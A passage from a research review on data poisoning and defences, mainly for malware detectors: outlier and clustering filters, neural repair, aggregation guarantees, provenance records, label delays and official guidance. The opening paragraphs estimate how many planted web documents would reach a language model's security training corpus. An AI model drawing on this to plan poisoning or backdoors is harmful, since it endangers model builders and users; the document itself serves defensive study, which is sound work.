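They also compared seven security training datasets, of which only Primus and RedSage were public. The RedSage release leaves out copyrighted material unless the owner agrees. Outsiders can search published data for poison, but Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can also study it to learn which sources and filters a builder uses.

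Their study roughly estimates how much hostile text would get through an ordinary web pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data, so 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The filters came from one open project, and others could give a very different figure. Builders of a security corpus would also reject most of these pages as off-topic.

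A fixed number of documents would take up a larger share of a security corpus than of a general one. Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.008% of Foundation-Sec's training text, 50 times their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's text. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish security model trained on about 170 million tokens. The same poisoned tokens would be 0.25% of that text. The model's builders do name their sources, which include 15 security blog feeds and a public archive of exploits. It is unclear how much the larger share would matter, since Souly and colleagues found that the poisoned share of the training text had little effect.

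Other projects also reuse published collections. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reuses Primus after filtering it for educational quality. The researchers lowered the usual threshold because security texts tend to score slightly worse than general ones. Anything false in Primus that passed this filter could reach models that Trend Micro did not help build.

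Builders disagree about how much open web text they need. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) used about 12.2 billion tokens of it, filtered for relevance, while *MiST* (2026) expands a small collection vetted by experts with synthetic text. The measured benefit of web text also varies. In the Primus experiments, curated text alone raised the combined score on security tests by 2.1%, web text alone by 11.5%, and both together by 15.9%. In the RedSage experiments, the average score on established security tests rose from 80.8% to 84.5% with curated text alone, to 82.7% with web text alone, and to 84.6% with both.

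This may be because most of the curated documents in Primus are short vulnerability records, while RedSage's are much longer and more varied. Leaving out the web text would apparently have lowered RedSage's score on these tests by about a tenth of a percentage point. The RedSage team would then have had fewer than half a million documents to check for hostile content, instead of more than 13 million.

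## Filtering poisoned samples and repairing trained detectors

Half a million documents are too many to read closely, and a commercial malware detector may train on hundreds of times as many files. Researchers have therefore designed automatic defences that do not require knowing who supplied each item. Some clean the training data, some repair a detector after training, and some limit how much influence any one file can have. All results so far come from laboratory tests, mostly on detectors the researchers had poisoned themselves.

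### Why outlier filters miss ordinary-looking poison

The simplest defence is to delete unusual files. An outlier filter scores each file by how much its features differ from the rest, and removes the files with the highest scores. One common filter, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. Unusual files end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The defender needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, but has to assume that the poisoned files are unusual.

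Suppose poison makes up a share *p* of the training set, and the filter removes a share *q* of the poisoned files and a share *r* of the genuine ones. The poisoned share afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

If 1% of the training files are poisoned and a filter removes 2% of all files, catching 90% of the poisoned ones reduces their share to about 0.1%. But if the poisoned files look as ordinary as the genuine ones, the filter removes 2% of each and the share stays at 1%. Utomo and colleagues saw both kinds of outcome when they used an isolation forest against different variants of the backdoor attack.

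Poisoned files can look ordinary because a clean-label backdoor changes only a few of a harmless program's features. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also report in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that several filters designed for image recognition, which look for anomalies inside a neural network, had failed in earlier work when applied directly to malware features.

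### What it costs to delete rare files

A stricter filter would catch more poison, but it would also delete more rare genuine files. If the defender expects only a clean-label backdoor, the filter can skip everything labelled malicious, since the poison is among the files labelled harmless. The genuine files it deletes are then unusual legitimate software, such as programs a company writes for itself, and the detector may later raise false alarms about similar programs.

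A defender who also worries about false labels has to filter the malware too, which can delay the detection of new threats. The Android data used in *PBP* contains 14,775 malware samples from 400 families, which range in size from 1 sample to 2,897 and average about 37. Removing the most unusual 2% of the malware would delete about 295 samples, as many as there are in eight average families or a much larger number of tiny ones.

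Every new malware family starts with few samples, and the BODMAS tests showed that detectors miss far more malware from families they have not trained on. A filter that deletes a new family's first samples delays the detector's training on that family. This would barely change overall accuracy, because a new family contributes so few files to the test set. Sending the rare files to analysts would avoid deleting them, but sending even 2% of the million new files that reach VirusTotal each day would give analysts 20,000 files a day to review.

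### Looking for what poisoned files share

Poisoned files that carry the same trigger resemble one another, even if none of them looks strange on its own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, use this resemblance to find them:

1. They train a substitute detector and use an explanation tool to list the feature values that push each file's verdict most strongly towards "benign".
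2. They link files that have many of these values in common, and divide the resulting network into communities of similar files.
3. They copy each community's shared values into the feature records of malware and run the substitute detector again. The community whose values make malware look most harmless becomes the suspect.
4. They search for a combination of values that is common in the suspect community and rare elsewhere, and delete every file that contains it.

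The third step distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary similarity, such as two programs having the same installer. An attacker chooses a trigger because it outweighs the signs of malware in the same file, which most signs of harmless software do not.

According to the abstract of *Make Data Reliable*, its method removed more than 99.0% of the backdoored files and wrongly removed fewer than 0.1% of the others. The code that wxt406611016 published under the same title shows tests on EMBER and the Contagio PDFs, poisoned with Severi and colleagues' original attack, and a run on EMBER with no attack.

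The defender needs no clean dataset and does not have to know the trigger, but the method is designed for triggers that are a fixed combination of feature values, strongly suggest harmless software and recur in many files. It would have little to detect if the attacker used label spoofing, which needs no trigger, or planted a single file, which was enough in one of Tian and colleagues' tests.

Removing 99% of the poisoned files can also leave many behind. If an attacker had planted 6,000, up to 60 could remain. Tian and colleagues needed only 30 for their backdoor, but their attack was different, so 60 leftover files might have no effect. To find out, the defender has to retrain the detector on the cleaned data and test it on malware containing the trigger. Wang and colleagues included this test in their measurements.

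### Building a clean set from the largest group

The 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues also groups similar files, but without trying to identify the trigger. They first reduce about 2,300 features to the 16 most useful for telling malware from benign software, because an effective trigger usually involves such features. They then cluster the files labelled benign. They assume that the largest cluster is clean, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden adds few files.

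The defender trains a detector on that cluster and all the malware, then measures its error on each remaining cluster. A detector that has not seen the trigger tends to do badly on files that contain it. The defender adds the clusters with the smallest errors, 5% of the total, to the clean set and trains the detector again, repeating this until 80% of the clusters are in the clean set. The defender can then discard the other 20% or "patch" them by replacing their most important feature values with values from clean files.

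The researchers tested this with LightGBM on 60,000 files from EMBER, running each experiment twice. The table shows the percentage of malware carrying the trigger that got past the detector.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Suspect clusters discarded | Suspect clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5 | 6.2 | 25.7 |
| 1% | 34.3 | 7.0 | 25.1 |
| 2% | 59.4 | 21.0 | 68.2 |

Discarding the clusters helped at every poisoning rate, and at 4% it reduced the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 6.2%. Patching, which was meant to preserve useful information from the suspect files, did little to stop the attack and sometimes made it more successful. It produced a false positive rate of about 1.65%, compared with slightly over 2% when the clusters were discarded. Both figures are far above the 0.1% that a commercial detector might aim for. Severi and colleagues warn that discarding clusters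 may harm a model most on "uncommon test points".

A variation worked better. Instead of discarding the last 20% of clusters, it discarded those on which the detector's error fell unusually sharply after the detector trained on them. This kept the attack's success between 5.6% and 7.0% at all four poisoning rates. A stealthier trigger got more poisoned files past the fixed 80% cut-off, but the variation reduced that trigger's success to below 2%.

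The defence was more precise on network traffic. For a detector of botnets (groups of hijacked computers under one person's control), discarding clusters reduced the attack's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5%, with false positive rates of 0.02% to 0.21%. However, the F1 score ranged from 86% to 97%, so at some poisoning rates the cleaned detector was noticeably worse at ordinary detection.

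The method assumes that every file labelled malicious is unpoisoned, so a harmless program mislabelled as malware through label spoofing would stay in the training set. Severi and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their defence, although doing so would probably make the backdoor less effective.

### Repairing a trained neural network

An organisation cannot clean its detector's training data if it bought the detector or no longer has the data. *PBP* is a repair method for this situation. The defender needs full access to the neural network and a small trusted set of malicious and harmless files, but does not need to know the trigger.

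A backdoor changes how some of the network's neurons respond, so the method first looks for those neurons. The defender trains a new network on the trustworthy files while forcing the average and spread of the signals in its layers to match those recorded in the suspect network. These statistics contain traces of the backdoor because they were recorded during training, when the suspect network was also processing poisoned files. The defender flags the neurons that change most as the new network learns to match the statistics as possibly affected by the backdoor.

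The defender then returns to the original network and adds a little random noise to its weights. The defender continues training it on the trustworthy files, but reverses the updates to the suspect neurons in every other round. The reversed updates push those neurons away from their old behaviour, while the normal rounds preserve the detector's ability to recognise malware.

The table shows results for a repair set equal to 10% of the training data. The Windows tests used Severi and colleagues' original backdoor, and the Android tests used Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects one malware family. All figures are percentages.

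| Data and poisoning rate | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.5% | 99.2 | 17.8 | 99.0 | 96.6 |
| Windows, 5% | 99.4 | 17.6 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9 | 3.8 | 98.5 | 96.8 |
| Android, 1% | 99.9 | 13.3 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Android, 5% | 99.7 | 0.9 | 98.6 | 96.9 |

The headline result, a fall from 100% to "almost 0%", therefore applies to the best Android cases. On Windows files, about one triggered sample in six still evaded detection. The five other repair methods in the comparison all left the attack's success rate on Windows above 99%. One of them was ordinary further training on clean files, which had been enough to neutralise D'Onghia and colleagues' simple triggers.

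The fall in accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6% means nearly 5,000 more errors on the Windows test set, which has 200,000 files, half of them harmless. *PBP* attributes the loss to false alarms. If nearly all the added errors are false alarms, the repaired detector flags an additional 5% or so of the harmless files. For a company that scans a million harmless files a day, that would mean roughly 50,000 extra false alarms daily. In the Android tests, another 20 rounds of ordinary training recovered part of the loss. At the lowest poisoning rate, accuracy rose to 98.2%, while the attack's success rate increased slightly to 5.7%.

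The repair also works only on neural networks, because it depends on their layers. A vendor that uses a tree-based detector such as LightGBM would have to clean its data and retrain.

### Where trustworthy files come from

*PBP* needs few trustworthy files. It worked on Android with 983 apps, about 1% of the training data, and did not need examples from every malware family. *PBP* suggests collecting malware from public archives and having a third party check the labels. But in a clean-label attack the labels are already correct, so checking them would not reveal poisoned harmless files. The paper leaves the effect of poison in the repair set for future work.

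Severi and colleagues avoided using a clean set because experts would have to examine each file for tampering, which costs far more than checking photographs. They also found that another repair method, Selective Amnesia, needed a lot of clean data. This method trains a network on random labels to erase what it has learned, then retrains it on clean examples. On their botnet detector, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data was too small to stop the attack. A 5% set reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even a 10% set did not stop the attack completely.

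Defenders can repair a detector with filtered data from its original training set, which takes less work than collecting new clean data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compared different kinds of data for repairing models and found that carefully filtered training data preserved a model's accuracy but sometimes failed to remove the backdoor.

A defender who has already caught an attack can also use the poisoned samples to find others. *SAGE* (2026) starts from a small number of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags training examples that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. In tests against seven clean-label attacks on standard benchmarks, none of which included malware, even a handful of confirmed poisoned examples helped substantially. The approach would suit a company in Microsoft's position in 2013, which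 had hundreds of crafted files, but it cannot help before somebody has recognised the first poisoned sample.

### Triggers that work without poison

Removing every poisoned sample may still not stop malware that carries the trigger. According to *PBP*, a Windows detector trained on clean data misclassified almost 90% of such malware. The attacker had built the trigger from features that already suggested harmless software, so the malware could evade the detector without any poisoning. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022) reports the same problem in EMBER detectors, where an unpoisoned detector correctly classified only 3.57% of the malware carrying a trigger.

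Some of the success that researchers attribute to a backdoor may therefore be ordinary evasion. This is not true of every attack, since Jigsaw Puzzle's trigger did not fool an unpoisoned Android detector at all. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test triggered malware on an unpoisoned detector as well.

The same 2022 work proposes Nested Training, which combines several models trained on different subsets of the data. It relies on backdoored models being unusually sensitive to small random changes in a poisoned file's features. The method raised accuracy on triggered malware to 93.2%, whether or not the detector had been poisoned. Severi and colleagues object that it takes a lot of computation and makes the detector worse overall.

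### One part, one model, one vote

The defences described so far might fail against an untested attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The method splits the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes the majority vote. It needs no clean data and no assumptions about the trigger or the labels.

The guarantee depends on how the data is split. A fixed formula assigns each sample to one of *k* parts using only that sample's contents, so inserting a new sample changes one part and doesn't move any other samples. If training always produces the same model from the same data, which requires fixing the order of the samples and the random numbers, the models trained on the other *k* − 1 parts stay the same, and at most one vote can change.

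One changed vote takes a vote from the winner and may give it to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by at most two. For an odd number of models and two possible verdicts, with *a* votes for the winner and *b* for the loser, the verdict is certain to survive *m* inserted samples, where

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{a-b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose five models judge a file.

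| Vote | Insertions the verdict is certain to survive |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

Two inserted samples can at most change a unanimous vote from 5 to 0 to 3 to 2. A third can reverse the result if all three land in different parts of the training data and each changes its model's vote. In practice, one sample will rarely change a model's vote, so the detector may withstand many more than two. But the guarantee covers only two inserted samples, which is very few for an open platform that accepts millions of files.

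Using more parts strengthens the guarantee, which can cover at most about half as many poisoned files as there are parts. To be certain of withstanding the 30 poisoned files Tian and colleagues used, a defender would need 61 parts and a unanimous vote, and each model would learn from fewer than 10,000 of EMBER's 600,000 files. Withstanding the 6,000 files in the original backdoor experiments would take 12,001 parts of about 50 files each, too few to train a useful malware detector.

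Levine and Feizi's image experiments show how quickly accuracy can fall when the training data is split into more parts. With 60,000 handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, they could use 1,200 parts and still classify 95.9% of the test images correctly. At least half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly after up to 448 insertions or deletions in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, accuracy with 50 parts was 70.2%, and the guarantee for half of the images covered up to nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five changes, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

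They obtained stronger guarantees against attackers who can change labels but cannot add samples. With 1,000 parts, the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 images were guaranteed to stay the same after up to 392 label changes. These guarantees do not cover label spoofing, because the attacker adds altered files and gets them mislabelled.

Splitting the data does not dilute the poison if the poisoned files are spread evenly, because each part then has the same poisoned share as the whole set. This may help explain why a voting method was among the six defences that did little against label spoofing in tests by Yang and colleagues.

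Later work improved the guarantee without removing the basic limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several models, whose training sets overlap in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both this method and the earlier one are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection if they use the most data-efficient models, although this depends on an unproved conjecture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not already fool an unpoisoned detector. The Windows trigger in the *PBP* tests usually fooled such a detector.

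Severi and colleagues rule out guaranteed defences for security products because the loss of accuracy would cause too many false alarms.

### A limit on average error

A much older result limits what any learning method can promise. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), consider an adversary who has unlimited computing power, knows the correct answers and controls a share *b* of the training examples, including their labels. No method can then guarantee an error rate below

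$$\frac{b}{1-b}$$

except for trivial learning problems. At *b* = 1%, the limit is 0.01 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01%.

A training set of 10,000 files shows where the formula comes from. The adversary controls 100 files, and the other 9,900 are genuine. Suppose 100 of the genuine files have identical features and the label "benign", and the adversary gives its 100 files the same features and the label "malicious". The training set would look the same if the two labels were swapped, so the detector cannot determine which label is genuine. It has to give identical files the same verdict, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. In that case it misclassifies 100 of every 9,900 genuine files, or 1.01%.

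Collecting more files does not help if the adversary's share stays the same. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for training sets of any size. Random labeling mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that many efficient methods can reach any desired accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped.

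The 1.01% limit is lower than many detectors' error rates without any poison, but it is a minimum for the worst case, so the actual damage could be greater. The limit may be lower for clean-label attacks, because a clean-label attacker is weaker than the adversary in the theorem, who chooses the labels.

More importantly, the theorem concerns error averaged over all files, which can be low even when a detector fails on one chosen target. Kearns and Li observe that a learner can ignore extremely rare examples because they contribute so little error. In the original backdoor experiments with 1% poisoning, the neural network's error rate on ordinary files was slightly below the theoretical limit, but it missed nearly all the malware that carried the trigger.

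## Recording where training data came from

A provenance record shows where a data item came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. A file's author can change the features that a statistical filter checks, but has much less control over this record. Provenance records also let a defender judge many files together, because one attacker's files often arrive through the same accounts or machines.

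### Leaving out one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a filter in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. The filter needs a trusted set, a collection of examples that the defender knows to be genuine.

1. The defender groups the untrusted training data by source, such as a device or a user account.
2. The defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one source's data.
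3. Both models classify the trusted set. If the model trained without the source does better, the defender deletes that source's data.
4. The defender repeats the comparison for each remaining source.

Suppose a company trains a malware detector on files from its customers (A), a partner company (B) and public uploads (C). Its trusted set has 1,000 files, and the table shows how many the detector classifies correctly in three situations.

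| Training data | Poison only in C | Poison in A, B and C | Poison in C, aimed at one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 940 | 940 | 970 |
| Without A | 925 | 934 | 958 |
| Without B | 931 | 937 | 962 |
| Without C | 972 | 935 | 966 |

When all the poison is in C, leaving out C raises the score from 940 to 972, so the company deletes C's files. When the attacker spreads the poison over all three sources, leaving out any one of them removes a third of the poison but also many genuine files. The score falls each time, so the company keeps all three sources. In the last column, the attacker wants the detector to miss a single program that is not in the trusted set. The company sees no damage in the score, and C's genuine files raise it slightly, so the company keeps C.

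Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated sensor network, not on malware. The network had ten legitimate devices and two malicious ones, which supplied 200 of the 1,000 training points. Without a defence, the poisoned data cut accuracy by about 20%. The filter helped only when it had at least 120 trusted points, and with 280 it worked almost as well as removing every poisoned point and nothing else.

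The filter's results were less consistent when the number of hostile devices varied. With 100 points per device, the filter helped when 10% to 40% of devices were hostile, but not when 50% or more were. With 50 points per device, it raised accuracy from 50% to 83% when half the devices were hostile. But when only 10% were hostile, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, presumably because it deleted honest devices' data.

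Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy and controls only some of the sources. They leave collusion between sources for future work. Limited control is a reasonable assumption for physical sensors, which an attacker has to break into one by one, but a much weaker one for a sharing platform that accepts files from anyone. The filter also requires training a new model for each source, which takes far less computation than testing every file separately but still a lot when there are thousands of uploaders.

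They also describe a version for defenders who have no trusted set. It splits each source's data evenly between training and testing, then removes the suspect source from both halves. If that source's data stayed in the test half, it could make the source's poisoned training data look useful. In a small simulation, deleting the poison from the training half alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model's answers on the poisoned test points were counted as errors. Deleting it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

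### What a signature proves

Provenance records are useful only if an attacker cannot forge them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes protecting training data with cryptography instead of relying on algorithms that look for poisoned data.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash. Changing even one byte of a file changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. A digital signature also identifies the sender, who signs the file with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file.

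These checks work well against tampering after collection. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of datasets that consist of links to other people's websites. When a site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content. Buying enough domains to poison one large image dataset effectively could cost as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash of every item, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect and reject it.

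Malware datasets often identify files by their hashes, so nobody can swap one program for another unnoticed. Joyce and colleagues do this for every file in EMBER2024. However, a file's hash does not protect its label, which is a separate entry in the dataset. The publisher would have to sign the labels to protect them, and the signature would show only that the publisher chose them, not that they are correct.

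A signature cannot show that the signed content is true. An attacker can sign a harmless program that contains a backdoor trigger, and the signature will be valid. The networks that received forged Tor scans could have signed their logs, and the logs would still have listed the wrong computers as the source. The guidance from the NSA and its partners includes a similar warning that provenance metadata alone does not establish whether content is "true".

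Signed records are still useful after somebody discovers an attack, because the defender can use them to find everything else that came from the same source, then delete it and retrain the model.

### Who supplies the harmless files

Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders distinguish public submissions from trusted collections and treat antivirus votes as only one piece of evidence. Builders have to accept malware from strangers, but they could take harmless software only from trusted sources, such as clean installations and software publishers.

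This would block the backdoor attacks that use harmless programs, because those programs would never enter the training set. It would also keep out malware that an attacker had altered to look harmless to antivirus engines. It would not stop an attacker from getting harmless programs labelled as malware, since the malicious half of the data would still include public uploads.

The argument for this rule is based on reasoning about how files enter the dataset, and no published experiment seems to have measured its effect on a poisoned malware detector. Microsoft set a practical precedent in 2013 by requiring partners to attest where their samples came from, but it did not publish any measurement of the effect either. The rule also relies on trusted sources, which could pass on poison hidden in a popular code library.

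The main drawback of this approach is coverage, since even the Milan researchers could not collect enough harmless software this way. A builder could instead keep public files but give them less weight in training. That might not be much protection, because in one laboratory test a single poisoned file planted a backdoor.

### Limits on near-identical files

Label spoofing usually needs several altered copies of the same program, which a builder can look for. When Joyce and colleagues selected files for EMBER2024, they used TLSH, a "fuzzy" hash that gives similar values for similar files. They discarded any file too close to one they had already chosen from the same week.

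They did this to make the dataset more varied and did not test whether it protects against poisoning. The label-spoofing attack by Yang and colleagues still succeeded more than half the time with five altered copies per target, so a limit of five would have weakened the attack without stopping it, though a limit of one might do better.

EMBER2024's rule compares files only within a week, so up to 52 near-identical files could get into its 52-week training set. The actual number would probably be much smaller, because Joyce and colleagues drew each week's files at random from a large pool. Such a limit would do less against a backdoor, because the poisoned files can be different programs that share only the trigger.

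A stricter limit reduces coverage, because successive versions of a program, whether legitimate or malicious, can be nearly identical. The comparison can also produce false matches. Joyce and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 0.00181% for their cut-off. If that rate applies to each pair of files, a file compared with 50,000 others would have 0.9 false matches on average, and the rule could discard many unrelated files.

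The same comparison could find near-identical files with opposite labels, which label spoofing tends to produce. But opposite labels are correct when criminals have added malicious code to a copy of a popular program, so someone would have to examine such pairs before deleting anything.

### How long to wait for a label

Antivirus verdicts often improve with time. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites an earlier study of 734,000 programs, which found that labels take time to settle and that vendors' corrections are mainly to the labels of malware they had missed. Waiting therefore helps most with malware that was wrongly labeled benign. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, which let them find the malware that every engine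 had missed at first.

Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait for labels to settle. Zhu and colleagues found that the few who waited chose periods from ten days to more than two years. Their daily scans suggest that waiting for every engine to settle is impractical, since after 50 days only 9.37% of files had reached a point after which no engine changed its verdict again during the study. A label that combines the engines' verdicts can be much steadier. The share of files whose label changed during the study fell from 41.6% when one detection was enough to label a file malicious to 3.1% when two were required.

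A stable label can still be wrong. The apps in the AndroVenom experiment averaged 13 detections, which Lan and colleagues note is within the range where labels tend to be stable. They had VirusTotal delete the apps and did not report any later scan, so it is unknown whether the engines would have corrected their detections. In *LAMDA*, only 24 of 44,383 Android malware samples from 2013 were labeled benign when the researchers checked again years later. This could be because nearly all the original labels were right or because engines rarely withdraw a detection.

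Waiting does nothing about a clean-label backdoor, because the labels are correct from the start.

The harm from a delay depends on what the detector has to catch. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on the following twelve weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so training data a few months old may be good enough for most known families. The detector did worse on 75 families missing from its training data, so a delay does the most harm with families like these.

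*ADAPT* (2025) also addresses the problem that reliable labels often arrive late while malware keeps changing. It uses pseudo-labels, meaning the existing detector labels new files and is then retrained on those labels. This avoids the wait, but a poisoned detector could pass its mistakes on to the next version. A vendor could also train on early antivirus labels and correct them at the next retraining, though some would be wrong for a few months.

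### Files that need a closer look

Yang and colleagues suggest checking doubtful labels further, for example by running the file in a sandbox or asking an analyst. They would do this when engines disagree widely, when the number of detections is close to the threshold, or when a label changes abruptly.

This is aimed at label spoofing, but its effect depends heavily on how "close" is defined. The altered harmless programs drew so many detections on VirusTotal that a builder with a threshold of five would label them malware rather than treat them as borderline. A builder who used the original EMBER's two thresholds could send everything in between for analysis instead of discarding it. That would catch more altered files but create much more work.

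Running a file can provide evidence that does not depend on antivirus signatures. The altered apps in the AndroVenom experiment did nothing harmful, so running them would have contradicted their "malicious" label. Disguised malware should still do something harmful when run, unless it detects the analysis machine and hides its behaviour. A harmless program carrying a backdoor trigger would pass the test because it is harmless.

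Analysts can examine only a few files, so in *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) have them label a small number of the most informative new ones. The detector learns from unlabelled files by matching each to a similar labelled one. This saves work, but one wrong label could affect what the detector learns from every file matched to it. The researchers designed the system for changing malware and assume that attackers do not know its training data or algorithms, so the paper is not evidence that the system protects against poisoning.

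### Keeping a trusted test set

A trusted test set can reveal damage after training, whatever the source of the poison. Its labels should not come from the same antivirus votes as the training labels, or both could contain the same mistakes. *AndroTruth* (2025) is a collection of Android malware whose family labels come only from experts' technical reports. This makes the labels more independent but limits the collection to malware that experts have already studied in detail.

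The test set also has to be large. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Testing 10,000 harmless files would produce only about ten. A malware vendor would learn very little about false alarms from 280 points, the number that was enough in the sensor experiment.

A larger test set alone does not help catch targeted attacks, because they barely change the average score. A better test set would include programs that the vendor must never block and recent samples of the malware its customers are most likely to encounter, with a separate score for each group. If such a set had included TikTok, the vendor would have noticed a detector that flagged it. A backdoor could still go undetected, because the defender does not know which trigger to test.

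Experts have to keep adding new files as software changes, and the vendor has to keep these files out of the training data. This is expensive, but it does not delay training or remove any data from it.

### What official guidance recommends

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced the joint guidance on 22 May 2025 in an alert titled *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, and encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance covers AI data in general and does not set out rules for malware datasets.

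The NSA and its partners recommend using authoritative sources where possible and recording the path that data takes through a system. They want this record kept in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not secretly alter old ones. They also recommend hashes to detect changes, a signature from whoever makes each revision, checks for anomalies and near-duplicates, and formal certification from suppliers that their data contains no known compromised material. An honest supplier could still certify a poisoned dataset if it had not discovered the poisoning.

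The agencies suggest accepting information from web pages collected without a trusted curator only if it appears on many sites. This would make an attack harder if the sites were independent, but security companies often copy each other's indicators and verdicts. The agencies also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it for now.

Their advice on telling poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in the data a model receives, is less convincing for malware detectors. They suggest that slow changes in performance are more likely to come from drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones from an attack. But targeted poisoning and backdoors may cause no visible change in performance, so the distinction between broad and targeted damage in NIST's 2025 guidance fits the laboratory evidence better.

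The agencies concede that filtering is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli think tank, Hershkovitz (2026) similarly argues that no single defence is reliable, and that government agencies should require provenance controls from the start of dataset creation and plan for some poisoning to get through. The primer is not official guidance, although Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the research.

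### Attackers who know the rules

No published work appears to have tested any of these curation rules against an attacker who knew about the rule and adapted to it. Baracaldo and colleagues came closest by giving the attacker more devices, but they made the poison with older methods not designed to evade their filter. Yang and colleagues name provenance checks, duplicate filtering, rescanning and manual review as defences that future work should test against their attack.

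Some of the rules would probably lose part of their value once attackers knew about them. The joint guidance recommends, for example, that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits for review before publishing a copy of their data. This works because other people can remove a false edit during the delay. A file uploaded to a sharing platform stays there without further effort from the attacker, so a waiting period helps only if antivirus engines correct their verdicts in the meantime.

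A limit on near-identical files would force an attacker to vary the copies more, which might weaken the attack, but nobody has measured by how much. Taking harmless software only from trusted sources depends less on secrecy, because an attacker who knew about the restriction would still have to get a poisoned program into one of those sources.
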